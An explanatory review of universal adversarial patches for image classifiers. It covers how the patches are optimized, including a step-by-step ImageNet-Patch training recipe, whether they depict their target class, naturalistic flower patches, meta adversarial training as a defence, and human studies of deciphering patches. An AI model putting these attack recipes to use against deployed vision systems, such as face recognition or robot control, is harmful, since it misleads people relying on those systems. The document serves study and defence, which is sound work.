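# What Universal Adversarial Patches Contain: Class Imagery, Supernormal Stimuli, Non-Robust Features and Shortcut Cues

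## How universal adversarial patches are made

A universal adversarial patch is a small image that causes an image classifier to output a chosen class in almost any scene where the patch appears. An attacker can print it as a sticker and leave it on a table, or add it to a photograph digitally. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique, and its main example makes classifiers output "toaster" for photographs of other things. Most earlier attacks altered images too slightly for people to notice, but a patch is visible, so people can study what it shows and why it has this effect.

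### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list. Most classifiers in the patch literature learned their labels from a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, that was used in an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset as having 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy after training. The organizers gathered the photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check them. Every image has exactly one label, even if it shows several objects, and the labels range from everyday things such as bananas to 120 separate breeds of dog.

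The network computes its probabilities in two stages. In the terms that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use, it first produces a raw score for each class, the logit, written zᵢ for class i. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

Pr(i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose an image gives "banana" a logit of 10 and "toaster" a logit of 6, with every other class far below. Softmax then assigns about 98% to banana. If something in the image raises the toaster logit to 15 and leaves the banana logit at 10, toaster gets over 99%. An attacker can therefore change the label without hiding the banana or lowering its logit.

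Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found changes, hardly visible to people, that made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a variety of photographs "ostrich". In Carlini and Wagner's definition, the attacker starts with an image x and a target class t that is not its correct label, and looks for an image x′ that is close to x by some measure of distance and that the classifier labels t. This is a targeted attack, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The search for x′ resembles training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. It follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the target probability.

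### Perturbations and patches

The simplest attacks alter one photograph at a time. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value in a photograph of a panda would increase the error of a network called GoogLeNet, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. This step is about the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record. According to Zhang and Li's (2018) survey, *Adversarial Examples*, the network's output went from "panda" at 57.7% to "gibbon" at 99.3%, though people cannot tell the two images apart. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many tiny changes add up to a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing every input by ε can shift the output by ε·m·n, and a color image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. The perturbation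 is specific to its image, so each new photograph needs its own computation.

A universal perturbation is one faint pattern that an attacker adds to every pixel of any image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a pattern that changes the predicted label on most images without changing any pixel value by more than a set limit. They set the limit at 10, on a scale where the brightest value in a typical photograph is about 250. On the validation images, the pattern changed the predicted label in 77.8% of cases for VGG-19 and 93.7% for VGG-F, the lowest and highest rates among the six networks tested. Although they chose no target class, the altered images clustered under a few "dominant labels".

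A universal adversarial patch replaces the pixels in one small region of a photograph, whereas a universal perturbation makes faint changes across the whole frame. The attacker picks the patch's target class in advance, as with the toaster sticker, the standard example. A patch covers perhaps a twentieth of the frame, but its pixels may take any value, so it can contain a recognizable picture. Much of the research on what adversarial signals contain used faint perturbations. Because of these differences, its results apply to patches only as far as experiments on patches confirm them.

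### The patch objective

Brown and colleagues define a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t). Its inputs are a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator applies t to the patch and pastes the result into x at location l. With a mask m that equals one where the patch falls and zero everywhere else, the output is

A(p, x, l, t) = m ⊙ t(p) + (1 − m) ⊙ x

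where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and t(p) stands for the patch after transformation and placement. The mask lets the patch have any shape. Because the formula contains only sums and products, gradients pass through it from the classifier's output back to the pixels of the patch.

The trained patch p̂ is then the solution of

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here ŷ is the target class, and E is the average over images x from a training set X, transformations t from a distribution T and locations l from a distribution L. The formula defines the patch that gives the target class the highest average log-probability across many backgrounds, positions, sizes and angles. Because of the logarithm, a placement that leaves the target class at 1% lowers the average far more than one that leaves it at 50%, so the search favors patches that work nearly everywhere over patches that work perfectly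 in a few places.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the averaging and named it expectation over transformation. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when a camera moves. Athalye and colleagues therefore drew new random transformations at every step of the optimization and adjusted the image to fool the classifier on average across them. They 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern came from this procedure, and a classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Their method kept the altered object looking close to the original. Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement, and in the workshop version of their paper they describe the result as an "unconstrained optimization problem". They also added averaging over backgrounds, which makes the patch universal.

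Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, spell out a full training run for ten patches with ten different targets, among them "banana", "plate" and "electric guitar":

1. Fill a square of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, with random values.
2. Take 20 photographs from 20 different classes, none of them the target class.
3. Paste the square into the photographs under a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a random shift of up to 68 pixels from the center.
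4. Run the results through three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet) and add up the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target class.
5. Compute the gradient of that sum with respect to the square's pixels, change the pixels so as to lower it, and repeat for 5,000 rounds.

Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the log-probability in Brown and colleagues' formula, summed over several networks. Brown and colleagues also trained one patch against five ImageNet networks at once: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Training against several networks discourages patterns that exploit a quirk of a single network. To test transfer, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. They measured each success rate on 400 randomly chosen test images per patch size, with the patch at a random position, and used an ordinary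 photograph of a toaster as the control.

For the physical demonstration, they photographed a tabletop with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then printed the patch, laid it on the table and took another photograph. The banana was still in view, but VGG16 classified this one as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch had been trained on five networks, including VGG16, so the demonstration shows that it still works after being printed and photographed, but not that it works on classifiers outside its training. The printed patch had some effect on Demitasse, a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

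The 99% is the classifier's confidence in one photograph. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the classifier outputs the target class. Some researchers use the same name for the share of images whose label changes to any other class, but only the first measure gives evidence that the classifier treats something in the patch as a sign of the target class. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted the ImageNet-Patch squares at thousands of positions in each validation image. For 84% of the images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, at least one position of the "plate" patch changed the label. That count includes every wrong label, so it does not separate the effect of the patch's content from the effect of covering up the object. Pintor and colleagues counted only outputs of the target class as successes.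 On networks trained on adversarial examples, their patches lowered accuracy about as much as on ordinary networks but almost never produced the target class.

Brown and colleagues' 2017 formulation is still in use. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defenses, restates their operator and objective as its starting point. Universal patches also work on vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts an image into tiles and computes relations among them. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) cites a success rate of up to 97.1% on one such model, ViT-B/16, for patches made by a trained generator network rather than by optimizing the pixels directly.

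### What the objective leaves open

No term in the objective measures whether the patch looks like a toaster, yet Brown and colleagues remark in the workshop version that the patch "sometimes resembles the target class". The optimization uses the networks' weights, some background photographs and random placements, and it scores a patch only by the probability of the target class. In Pintor and colleagues' procedure, the patch starts as noise and the backgrounds contain no labeled example of the target, so any banana shape in their banana patch must come from the networks, through the gradient.

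Patches that look very different can meet the same training objective. Brown and colleagues trained disguised patches by adding a penalty for distance from a tie-dye pattern and a mask in the shape of a peace sign, and these patches kept much of their effect on the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found similar variety in universal perturbations when they shuffled the training images into five different orders and got five patterns that had little in common pixel by pixel. Finding a recognizable picture in one patch therefore does not establish that patches need one. The classifier may also have learned an object's shape even if a patch does not show it.

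Brown and colleagues believed that patches work because they are more salient to a network than any real object. They reasoned that, since each ImageNet photograph has one correct label, a network must learn to pick out the most salient item in the frame. They did not test this explanation. It would explain why a sticker can override a banana, but not which properties make the sticker salient or whether those properties have anything to do with toasters.

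"What does the patch contain?" can mean three different things, and each requires different evidence. One is what people see in the patch. An experimenter can test this by showing the patch to people who do not know the target class and recording what they call it. Measurements on the classifier cannot answer this question, because the answer depends on human vision.

Another question is which parts of the patch affect the classifier's output. To test a part, the experimenter covers or alters it, runs the network again and measures the change in the target logit. The part that people recognize may not be the part that raises the logit. For example, someone might identify a toaster by its two slots while most of the logit comes from a metallic sheen around them, or from a fine texture that people wouldn't think to mention.

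If the sheen does raise the toaster logit, the remaining question is why the classifier learned to respond to it. It may have done so because most toasters in the training photographs are shiny, because shiny kitchen surfaces often surround toasters, or for reasons that have little to do with toasters. Any of these would produce the same patch and the same change in the logit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the training photographs, or train a second network on altered ones and see whether its response to the sheen changes.

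## Pictures of the target class inside patches

Class imagery is patch content that a person can recognize as the target class, and it comes in three grades. Whole-object imagery shows the complete object, such as a toaster with its body, slots and lever in the right places. Part imagery shows one identifiable piece, such as the slots. Texture imagery shows a color or surface typical of the class without an object's outline, such as chrome for a toaster or yellow blotches on black for a fire salamander.

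The kind of imagery in a patch affects what it can reveal about a classifier. If a patch that starts as random noise ends up showing a whole toaster, the network's weights must hold some information about how a toaster's parts fit together. Texture imagery requires much less information, because a network that responds to chrome anywhere in the frame, however it is arranged, could produce it.

### The toaster patch

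Brown and colleagues thought that people who noticed a patch like their toaster sticker might take it for art, and they did not describe the sticker as looking like a toaster. The claim that it shows its target comes from later work. *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (Doan, Xue and colleagues, 2021) compares its own patches with the toaster patch, which it describes as "visibly revealing the target class". By contrast, the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the patch "does not look like a real object".

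Both descriptions can be right. A sticker can suggest a toaster through a slot or a metallic surface without looking like a photograph of one. It then has part or texture imagery but does not show a whole object. Neither work reports asking people who did not know the target what the sticker depicts, so both descriptions are the impressions of researchers who already knew it.

A picture of the whole object is also not enough to make a strong patch. Brown and colleagues used an ordinary photograph of a whole toaster as a control, and it performed much worse than the optimized patches. The optimized patches must therefore have some property that the photograph lacks or has only weakly.

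### Other documented cases

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg published LaVAN, short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", in 2018. Like Brown and colleagues, they optimized a small region of the image toward a chosen class. Pintor and colleagues write that LaVAN keeps the patch small by placing it where the image has no other object. They list shifts in position as the only transformation in its training, whereas Brown and colleagues also varied size and rotation. In Doan and colleagues' comparison, which covers 14 target classes on the network Inception-v3 with patches that fill 2% of the image, LaVAN's average success rate is 74.1%, or 28.3% if only predictions with at least 90% confidence count.

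LaVAN's title describes its patches as "noise", but that does not settle whether they contain class imagery. Doan and colleagues call the toaster patch a "noise-pattern patch" in the same sentence in which they say that it reveals the toaster. Their survey does suggest a difference between LaVAN's patches and those of Brown and colleagues. They showed 250 people three patches of each kind and asked which ones looked natural. Brown and colleagues' patches scored 12.0% and LaVAN's scored 0.4%. LaVAN's narrower training may explain part of the gap, since a pattern that has to survive rotation and resizing cannot depend on exact pixel values, which favors larger shapes. Nobody has tested that explanation on these patches, and the survey did not ask people whether a patch showed its target.

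The most explicit reports of class imagery come from Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. They attacked networks that they had trained in several different ways on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced dataset with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each patch was 24 × 24 pixels, about 14% of the image. For each network they ran many attack settings and pasted the strongest patches onto a photograph of a chimpanzee. They write that the patch often resembles the class the network then predicts, giving a police van, a ladybug, an orange and a fire salamander as examples, and that a person would very likely still call the picture a chimpanzee.

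The paper specifies the resemblance only for the salamander patch, which has the animal's "characteristic texture", so that patch contains texture imagery. The orange patch is hard to grade because an orange has few visible features besides its color and rind. For the police van, the paper does not say whether the patch shows a vehicle or just its colors. It also gives no count of the patches that resemble their target class, so "often" is an impression.

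The toaster patch was made for a chosen class, but the formula that Metzen and colleagues give for their test attack has no preselected target. The attack changes the patch to increase the error on the correct label, and the network then predicts whichever wrong class the search reaches. The patch that produced the label "police van" still looked like a police van, so class imagery can appear even when the attacker has not chosen a class.

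ImageNet-Patch, released by Pintor and colleagues, contains ten patches that target soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. They print each patch above its label and report success rates, but they don't measure how closely the patches resemble their targets. Their results on networks not used to optimize the patches give some indirect evidence that the patches contain something these networks also associate with the target. On GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception-v3, the target was the top prediction for only 9.0%, 1.7% and 10.6% of images, but it was among the ten highest-scoring classes for 48.2%, 14.1% and 42.6%. A class picked at random would be in the top ten about 1% of the time.

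That shared content could be a visible banana, or a pattern that networks have in common and people do not notice. Results from three networks trained on adversarial examples suggest the second. These networks classify more than half of unaltered photographs correctly, but the target reached their top ten for only 3.4% to 5.1% of the patched images. If the patches showed clear bananas and cups, the figures would probably be higher. This evidence is weak, since even a clear picture of a banana might not get banana into the top ten when it fills only 5% of a busy scene.

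### What changes the picture

The target class probably affects how much class imagery a small patch can hold. A typewriter keyboard repeats its keys across its surface, so a 50-pixel square can show the class with texture alone. A plate has few surface marks, so a patch would need to include its round outline. This is a guess from the look of the objects, because neither Pintor and colleagues nor Metzen and colleagues measured resemblance class by class.

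The effect of the starting image is better documented. Metzen and colleagues began some searches with random values and others with training photographs cropped or shrunk to the size of the patch. On the network with ordinary training, the strongest patch from a random start caused the chimpanzee to be classified as a "pop bottle", while the strongest one from a photograph caused it to be classified as a "lifeboat". The network thus has several weaknesses, and the starting point influences which one the search finds.

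A photograph used to start the search can also leave traces in the finished patch. The search that produced the orange started from a photograph, and Metzen and colleagues do not say what it showed. If it showed an orange, some of the resemblance was there before the optimization began. The ladybug is better evidence because its search started from random values, so the likeness came from the network. Metzen and colleagues also cite a finding by Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) that texture taken from images can mislead a classifier without further optimization, though this does not show how often texture alone is enough.

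The police van and the salamander came from attacks with a low-frequency constraint. At every step, the procedure removes the patch's spatial frequencies above a cutoff, which deletes fine speckle and leaves broad areas of color. Although the constraint limits the attacker, Metzen and colleagues found that it can make the search better behaved and lead to stronger patches. It may also make class imagery easier for people to see, since two of their four examples come from attacks that used it, but they did not compare how recognizable patches were with and without it.

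A smoothness penalty has a similar purpose. It adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and counts the total against the patch, which discourages speckle without forbidding it. *TRAP* (2026) combines such a penalty with a way to choose the patch's appearance in words. Its patches attack vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, so they are not patches against ImageNet classifiers. The method uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors so that matching pictures and captions lie close together. With z_δ as the vector of the patch and z_p as the vector of a prompt such as "a realistic flower", the added loss is

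L = 1 − z_δ · z_p

Both vectors have length one, so the loss is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The procedure computes the loss for the whole patch and for random crops, so that both the overall picture and the local texture match the prompt. The resulting patches have flower-like or tree-like textures. In this setup the attacker chooses the visible content separately from the behavior the patch is meant to cause, so the look of a finished patch may reflect the prompt more than the model under attack.

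### Vision transformers and models that link images to text

Most of the cases above come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead divide the image into tiles, and Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, notes that earlier attacks worked only if the patch lined up exactly with those tiles. Shao used a generator network instead of optimizing the pixels directly, and the resulting patches force a chosen class from any position. They also work after random noise, brightness limits and color transfer are applied. The target class's typical color is therefore unlikely to be all that these patches contain, but this result doesn't show what else is in them.

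Recent work has focused more on whether such attacks succeed than on what the patches depict. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested realistic-looking patches on models that decide whether an image contains a person. They confirmed that techniques developed for convolutional networks also work on transformers, though the results varied widely with the scale and method of the model's pre-training. Because the patches had to look realistic, they don't show what patches optimized against a transformer would look like without that constraint.

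*Attacks on multimodal models* (2024) describes patches that target two transformers, ViT-L-14 and ViT-B-16. Some of the patches for ViT-L-14 contain legible text that partly matches the target class, and the text is even clearer on smaller stickers and in smaller models. The paper attributes this to text, even text that a person can read, being easier to produce for such a model than a meaningful picture.

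A written word does not fit any of the three grades. The letters "toaster" are not a toaster, a part of one or its typical surface, but anyone who reads English would name the class from them. Models trained on images paired with text probably respond to written words more than ImageNet classifiers do because of their training data. They have many chances to connect a word in a picture with the same word in its caption, whereas ImageNet classifiers learn only from numbered labels. For image-text models, a search for class imagery that considers only objects and surfaces would miss the clearest evidence.

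*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also found text-like elements, though in universal perturbations rather than patches. It made these perturbations with CLIP image encoders and no target class. According to the paper, earlier untargeted perturbations generally had no recognizable content, while targeted ones often had features of their target. The new ones looked like buildings with nonsensical writing scattered among them, but CLIP's encoders matched the building-like patterns to unrelated concepts, including cheese-related objects. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that resembled such images, so part of what people see in these perturbations reflects the training data.

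The cheese example shows that CLIP and a person can disagree widely about what a patch depicts, so grading class imagery automatically by recording which class CLIP matches to each patch may be unreliable. The same caution applies to the flower-like patches in *TRAP*, whose loss rewards whatever CLIP scores as a flower. *TRAP* also describes the flowers as recognizable, but that is a human judgment, separate from the CLIP score.

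### Training against patches

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set together with their correct labels. It is expensive for universal patches, because each patch needs a long optimization of its own and goes out of date as the network changes. Metzen and colleagues reduced the cost by storing patches and improving them while the network learned. Their method, meta adversarial training, works as follows on Tiny ImageNet:

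1. Create 1,000 patches, give each a fixed target class, and start each one as a shrunken training photograph of that class.
2. For every training image, draw five stored patches at random, paste them in, and keep the one that causes the largest error.
3. Adjust this patch for five gradient steps toward its target class.
4. Train the network to give the image its correct label in spite of the patch.
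5. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way toward the adjusted version.

They then attacked the finished network with new patches. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

| Training method | No patch | Patch from random start | Patch from photograph | Low-frequency patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Earlier method with a single evolving patch | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 |
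| Meta adversarial training, stored patches start as noise | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 |
| Meta adversarial training, stored patches start as photographs | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 |

Attacks on the network in the last row produced no interpretable patches. Patches that Metzen and colleagues had made against the other networks, including the ones with visible class imagery, did not fool it. Step 1 may explain this. During training, the network saw many small pictures of other classes pasted into photographs, always with the label of the original photograph, so a small police van in the corner stopped being a reason to output "police van". The third row supports this explanation, because a network trained with stored patches that started as noise remained vulnerable to patches that began as photographs and to low-frequency patches.

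The strongest attacks lowered this network's accuracy only from 59% to 53%, so its uninterpretable patches mostly failed. They therefore do not show that a patch without class imagery could defeat the network.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector to find traffic lights in street scenes and attacked it with patches that covered 0.45% of the image. A patch optimized against a detector with meta adversarial training "bears a resemblance to traffic lights". When the stored patches started from photographs, attacks that began with either random values or a crop converged on a red and cyan pattern that did not really fool the detector. Training against patches therefore does not always remove class imagery. The remaining error is also mild in this task, because a detector that marks a picture of a traffic light as a traffic light is nearly right.

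### Patches that do without class imagery

If a patch can work without any visible trace of its target, class imagery is a common by-product of the optimization but not a requirement. The first evidence that it can came from the tie-dye patches of Brown and colleagues, which still worked although a penalty kept them close to the tie-dye pattern. The same paper describes a stricter disguise, meant to make the patch less noticeable to people, in which no pixel may differ from a chosen starting image by more than a fixed amount ε.

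Disguising the toaster patch weakened it. In Doan and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, the disguised version was significantly less effective than their own patches, which performed about as well as the undisguised one. The penalty may have suppressed class imagery that contributed to the effect, or any restriction on the pixels may weaken an attack, whatever it suppresses. The tie-dye experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also does not prove that imagery was absent, since the penalty allows some departure from the pattern and a swirl of color could hide a shiny surface.

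Doan and colleagues made patches that look like flowers, which they call TnTs. They trained a generator network on 945 flower photographs from the web to turn 128 numbers into a picture of a flower. The attack keeps the generator fixed. It repeatedly creates a flower, removes the background, pastes the flower into a batch of images, and uses the classifier's gradient to change the 128 numbers so that the target class becomes more likely. Because every candidate comes from the generator, the result stays close to a natural flower. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, four such flowers had success rates between 94.1% and 95.1%. Flowers covering less than about 10% of the image did not work as well, and small patches had to look less natural to succeed.

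They also tested whether any flower would work by pasting 256 random flowers, each covering about 20% of the image, into 1,000 ImageNet images. The error rate was 30.5%, compared with 21.1% for the same images without a patch. The flowers from the search must therefore have had some property that ordinary flowers lack.

That experiment is less decisive than it looks because of its four ImageNet targets: custard apple, artichoke, pineapple and conch. The first three have overlapping scales or bumps, much like layers of petals, and a conch has a spiral. A flower could contain texture imagery for any of these classes and still look like a flower. Doan and colleagues say they chose the targets at random, but they do not discuss this similarity.

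Their results on other datasets are harder to explain by resemblance. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, flowers made a network output "car" with a success rate of up to 90.1%. In a face recognition task, a flower covering 20% of the picture made the network identify people as Barack Obama in up to 97.3% of cases. A flower doesn't obviously look like a car or Obama's face, so a patch doesn't need class imagery to fool some classifiers. The results are weaker evidence about ImageNet classifiers, which choose among far more labels, because a label may be easier to force when there are fewer of them.

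Attacks that tailor a patch to one photograph can hide the patch even better. *IAP* (2025) makes nearly invisible patches that cause ImageNet images to be classified as a chosen class, and *Seeing Isn't Believing* keeps each patch similar to a seed image. These results don't carry over directly to universal patches, which have to supply the evidence for their target in every scene and can't exploit what a particular photograph already contains.

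Doan and colleagues' survey of 250 people confirms that the flowers pass as natural pictures. The flowers scored 90.0%, compared with 12.0% for Brown and colleagues' patches. In a second survey, they scored 89.6%, compared with 97.2% for real flower photographs. Participants judged only whether each image looked natural, so the surveys don't show whether the flower aimed at "artichoke" reminded them of an artichoke.

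## Whether people can name the target class from a patch

Doan et al. and the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* disagree about whether the toaster patch looks like a toaster. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already described its features as "toaster-like to a human". But someone who expects a toaster can see one in a gray smear with two dark bars, so a fair test needs people who do not know the target class.

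### Matching patches to labels

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images. They told online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then showed them pictures that had produced such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

The sixth experiment is the most relevant to patches. It used 22 photographs from LaVAN, which changes only a small region away from the main object. Each photograph had a patch in its bottom right corner that made Inception-v3 output the target class with more than 75% confidence. Participants chose between the target class and a label drawn at random from the other photographs' targets, and saw five ImageNet photographs of each class next to its label. For example, the target for a photograph of a subway train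 was "milk can", and participants could compare the patch with five pictures of milk cans.

Of the 195 participants whose data Zhou and Firestone kept, 87% picked the target class more often than chance. Participants also beat chance on each of the 22 images. Zhou and Firestone mention that LaVAN's creators noticed that their patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target class. At least some of these patches therefore contain class imagery.

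The task was easy, however. Because the wrong label was random, it usually named something quite unlike the target, and participants could often choose correctly by color alone. The example photographs also let them match the patch by texture instead of recognizing an object in it. A patch with yellow and black blotches looks more like five photographs of jaguars than five of milk cans, even if nobody would have thought of a jaguar unprompted. Participants also saw each patch in only one corner of one photograph, whereas a universal patch has to work across scenes, positions and sizes.

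Zhou and Firestone expected their result to extend to universal patches. They wrote of the toaster patch that "the sticker itself looks quite like a toaster" and suspected that people could decipher other attacks in the same way. They did not test the sticker in any experiment, so this is another impression from people who knew the target.

### Two ways of counting agreement

The 87% is a percentage of participants, so someone who picked the target for 12 of the 22 patches counts as much toward it as someone who picked the target for all 22. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and instead reported mean agreement, the average percentage of images on which a participant chose the machine's label. Mean agreement for the LaVAN images was 73.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

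The table shows both measures for all eight experiments. "Fooling images" are abstract patterns, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, that a network confidently labels as familiar objects.

| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | 2, wrong label random | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 2, wrong label is the machine's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
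| Fooling images | 48, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48, answer "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| LaVAN photographs | 2, with example photographs | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Views of altered 3D objects | 2, with example photographs | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

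The share of participants above chance is between 81% and 98% in every row, while mean agreement ranges from barely better than guessing to almost 25 points better. Dujmović and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary group of blindfolded participants who pick one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 images. The probability that such a person matches the machine exactly k times is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

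where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. About 36% of the group would match the machine on no image, 37% on exactly one, and 26% on two or more. Since the average is one match, Zhou and Firestone's method counts everyone with two or more as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. That adds up to about 45% of people who have seen nothing at all.

The real participants' 88% is still far above 45%, and Dujmović and colleagues accept that people did better than guessing. But the share of participants doesn't measure how much better they did. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

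The same caution applies to the LaVAN patches, where participants would score 50% on Zhou and Firestone's measure by guessing. If every participant had a 60% chance of choosing the target for each patch, about 83% of them would count as above chance, not far from the 87% observed. The mean score was 73.5%, so the effect was stronger than in this 60% case. People would average 73.5% if they could tell the right label for just under half of the patches and guessed on the rest.

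### When the other labels also fit

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using simple features, such as a color or a curve, to rule out the wrong label. To test this, they showed 100 people ten of the fooling images, each with the network's label and three other ImageNet classes that shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labeled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On average, participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who saw the same images with random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

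The test with competing labels is hard but reasonable, because people would still recognize a photograph of a volcano among those four choices. If people can pick an image's class from random labels but barely can from competing ones, that is what we would expect from texture imagery, whose color or surface fits the target class and several others. Nobody has repeated the LaVAN experiment with competing labels, so it is unknown whether the 73.5% would hold up.

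Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. In the 48-label task, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 fooling images. One of the few images with high agreement looked like a chain-link fence. An image labeled "computer keyboard" showed repeated rectangles and had lower agreement, though still above chance. Both classes have repeating surfaces, which fits the guess that such classes are the easiest to show in a small square.

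Fooling images for the same class could differ in whether people recognized the class. For each of ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the most and least typical of five fooling images. New participants then matched each chosen image to one of four labels, the network's own and three random alternatives. They agreed with the network well above the 25% chance level for the most typical images and significantly below it for the least typical, although the networks were equally confident about both. If patches vary as much, people's ability to recognize one toaster patch is weak evidence that they will recognize another made by the same procedure.

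### The knowable-noise conjecture

Zhou and Firestone proposed a general rule, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It predicts that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class, provided that:

- the changes to the image are visible to a physical sensor, such as the eye;
- the image is robust and transferable, so that it still works after changes such as rotation and on other networks;
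- the system under attack recognizes a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

Adversarial images may share real visual features with the class they imitate, which Zhou and Firestone suggest could also explain why an image made for one network often fools another. Universal patches are natural candidates for this conjecture because they are visible and their training averages over rotations and positions. They fit the transfer part of it less well, because networks left out of the optimization seldom predicted the target class when shown Pintor and colleagues' patches.

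Several results only appear to contradict the conjecture. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. Participants shown three of these images did no better than chance at picking the one that matched the target, and no image had significant agreement. Patches are made in a similar way, but this method did not average over rotations, positions or backgrounds. The images are therefore not robust in the conjecture's sense, so the conjecture doesn't cover them.

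A more serious challenge comes from an experiment in which Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks had given the same label with high confidence. Participants agreed with the networks less often than chance would predict when choosing among competing labels, but much more often than chance when choosing among random labels. Two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The images transferred between networks, but this did not make them readable to people.

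Before the experiment, Dujmović removed any images that seemed to be real examples of their class. This weakens the evidence, because the conjecture is about what an attack tends to produce and the removed images would have supported it. The paper does not report how many were removed.

The flower patches of Doan and colleagues are not clear counterexamples either. The patches that look least like their targets fooled a ten-class network and a face recognition system, neither of which recognizes a wide range of images. The conjecture is also only about what attacks "tend" to do, so one patch whose target people can't name would not refute it. A proper test would need human judgments of many patches.

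A network's confidence may be a poor guide to what people see. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in more independent ways than the natural images people assign to it, by several orders of magnitude. A search for any image that a network classifies as a toaster can therefore end at many images that people wouldn't recognize as anything. Averaging over positions and backgrounds rules out some of these images, but nobody has measured how many.

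Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested people on whole images, not patches, using networks adversarially trained against faint perturbations. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one network confidently assigned to one class, such as "lion", and another network to a different class, such as "race car". Ten people chose between the two classes for each of the 1,008 resulting pictures. The classifications of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

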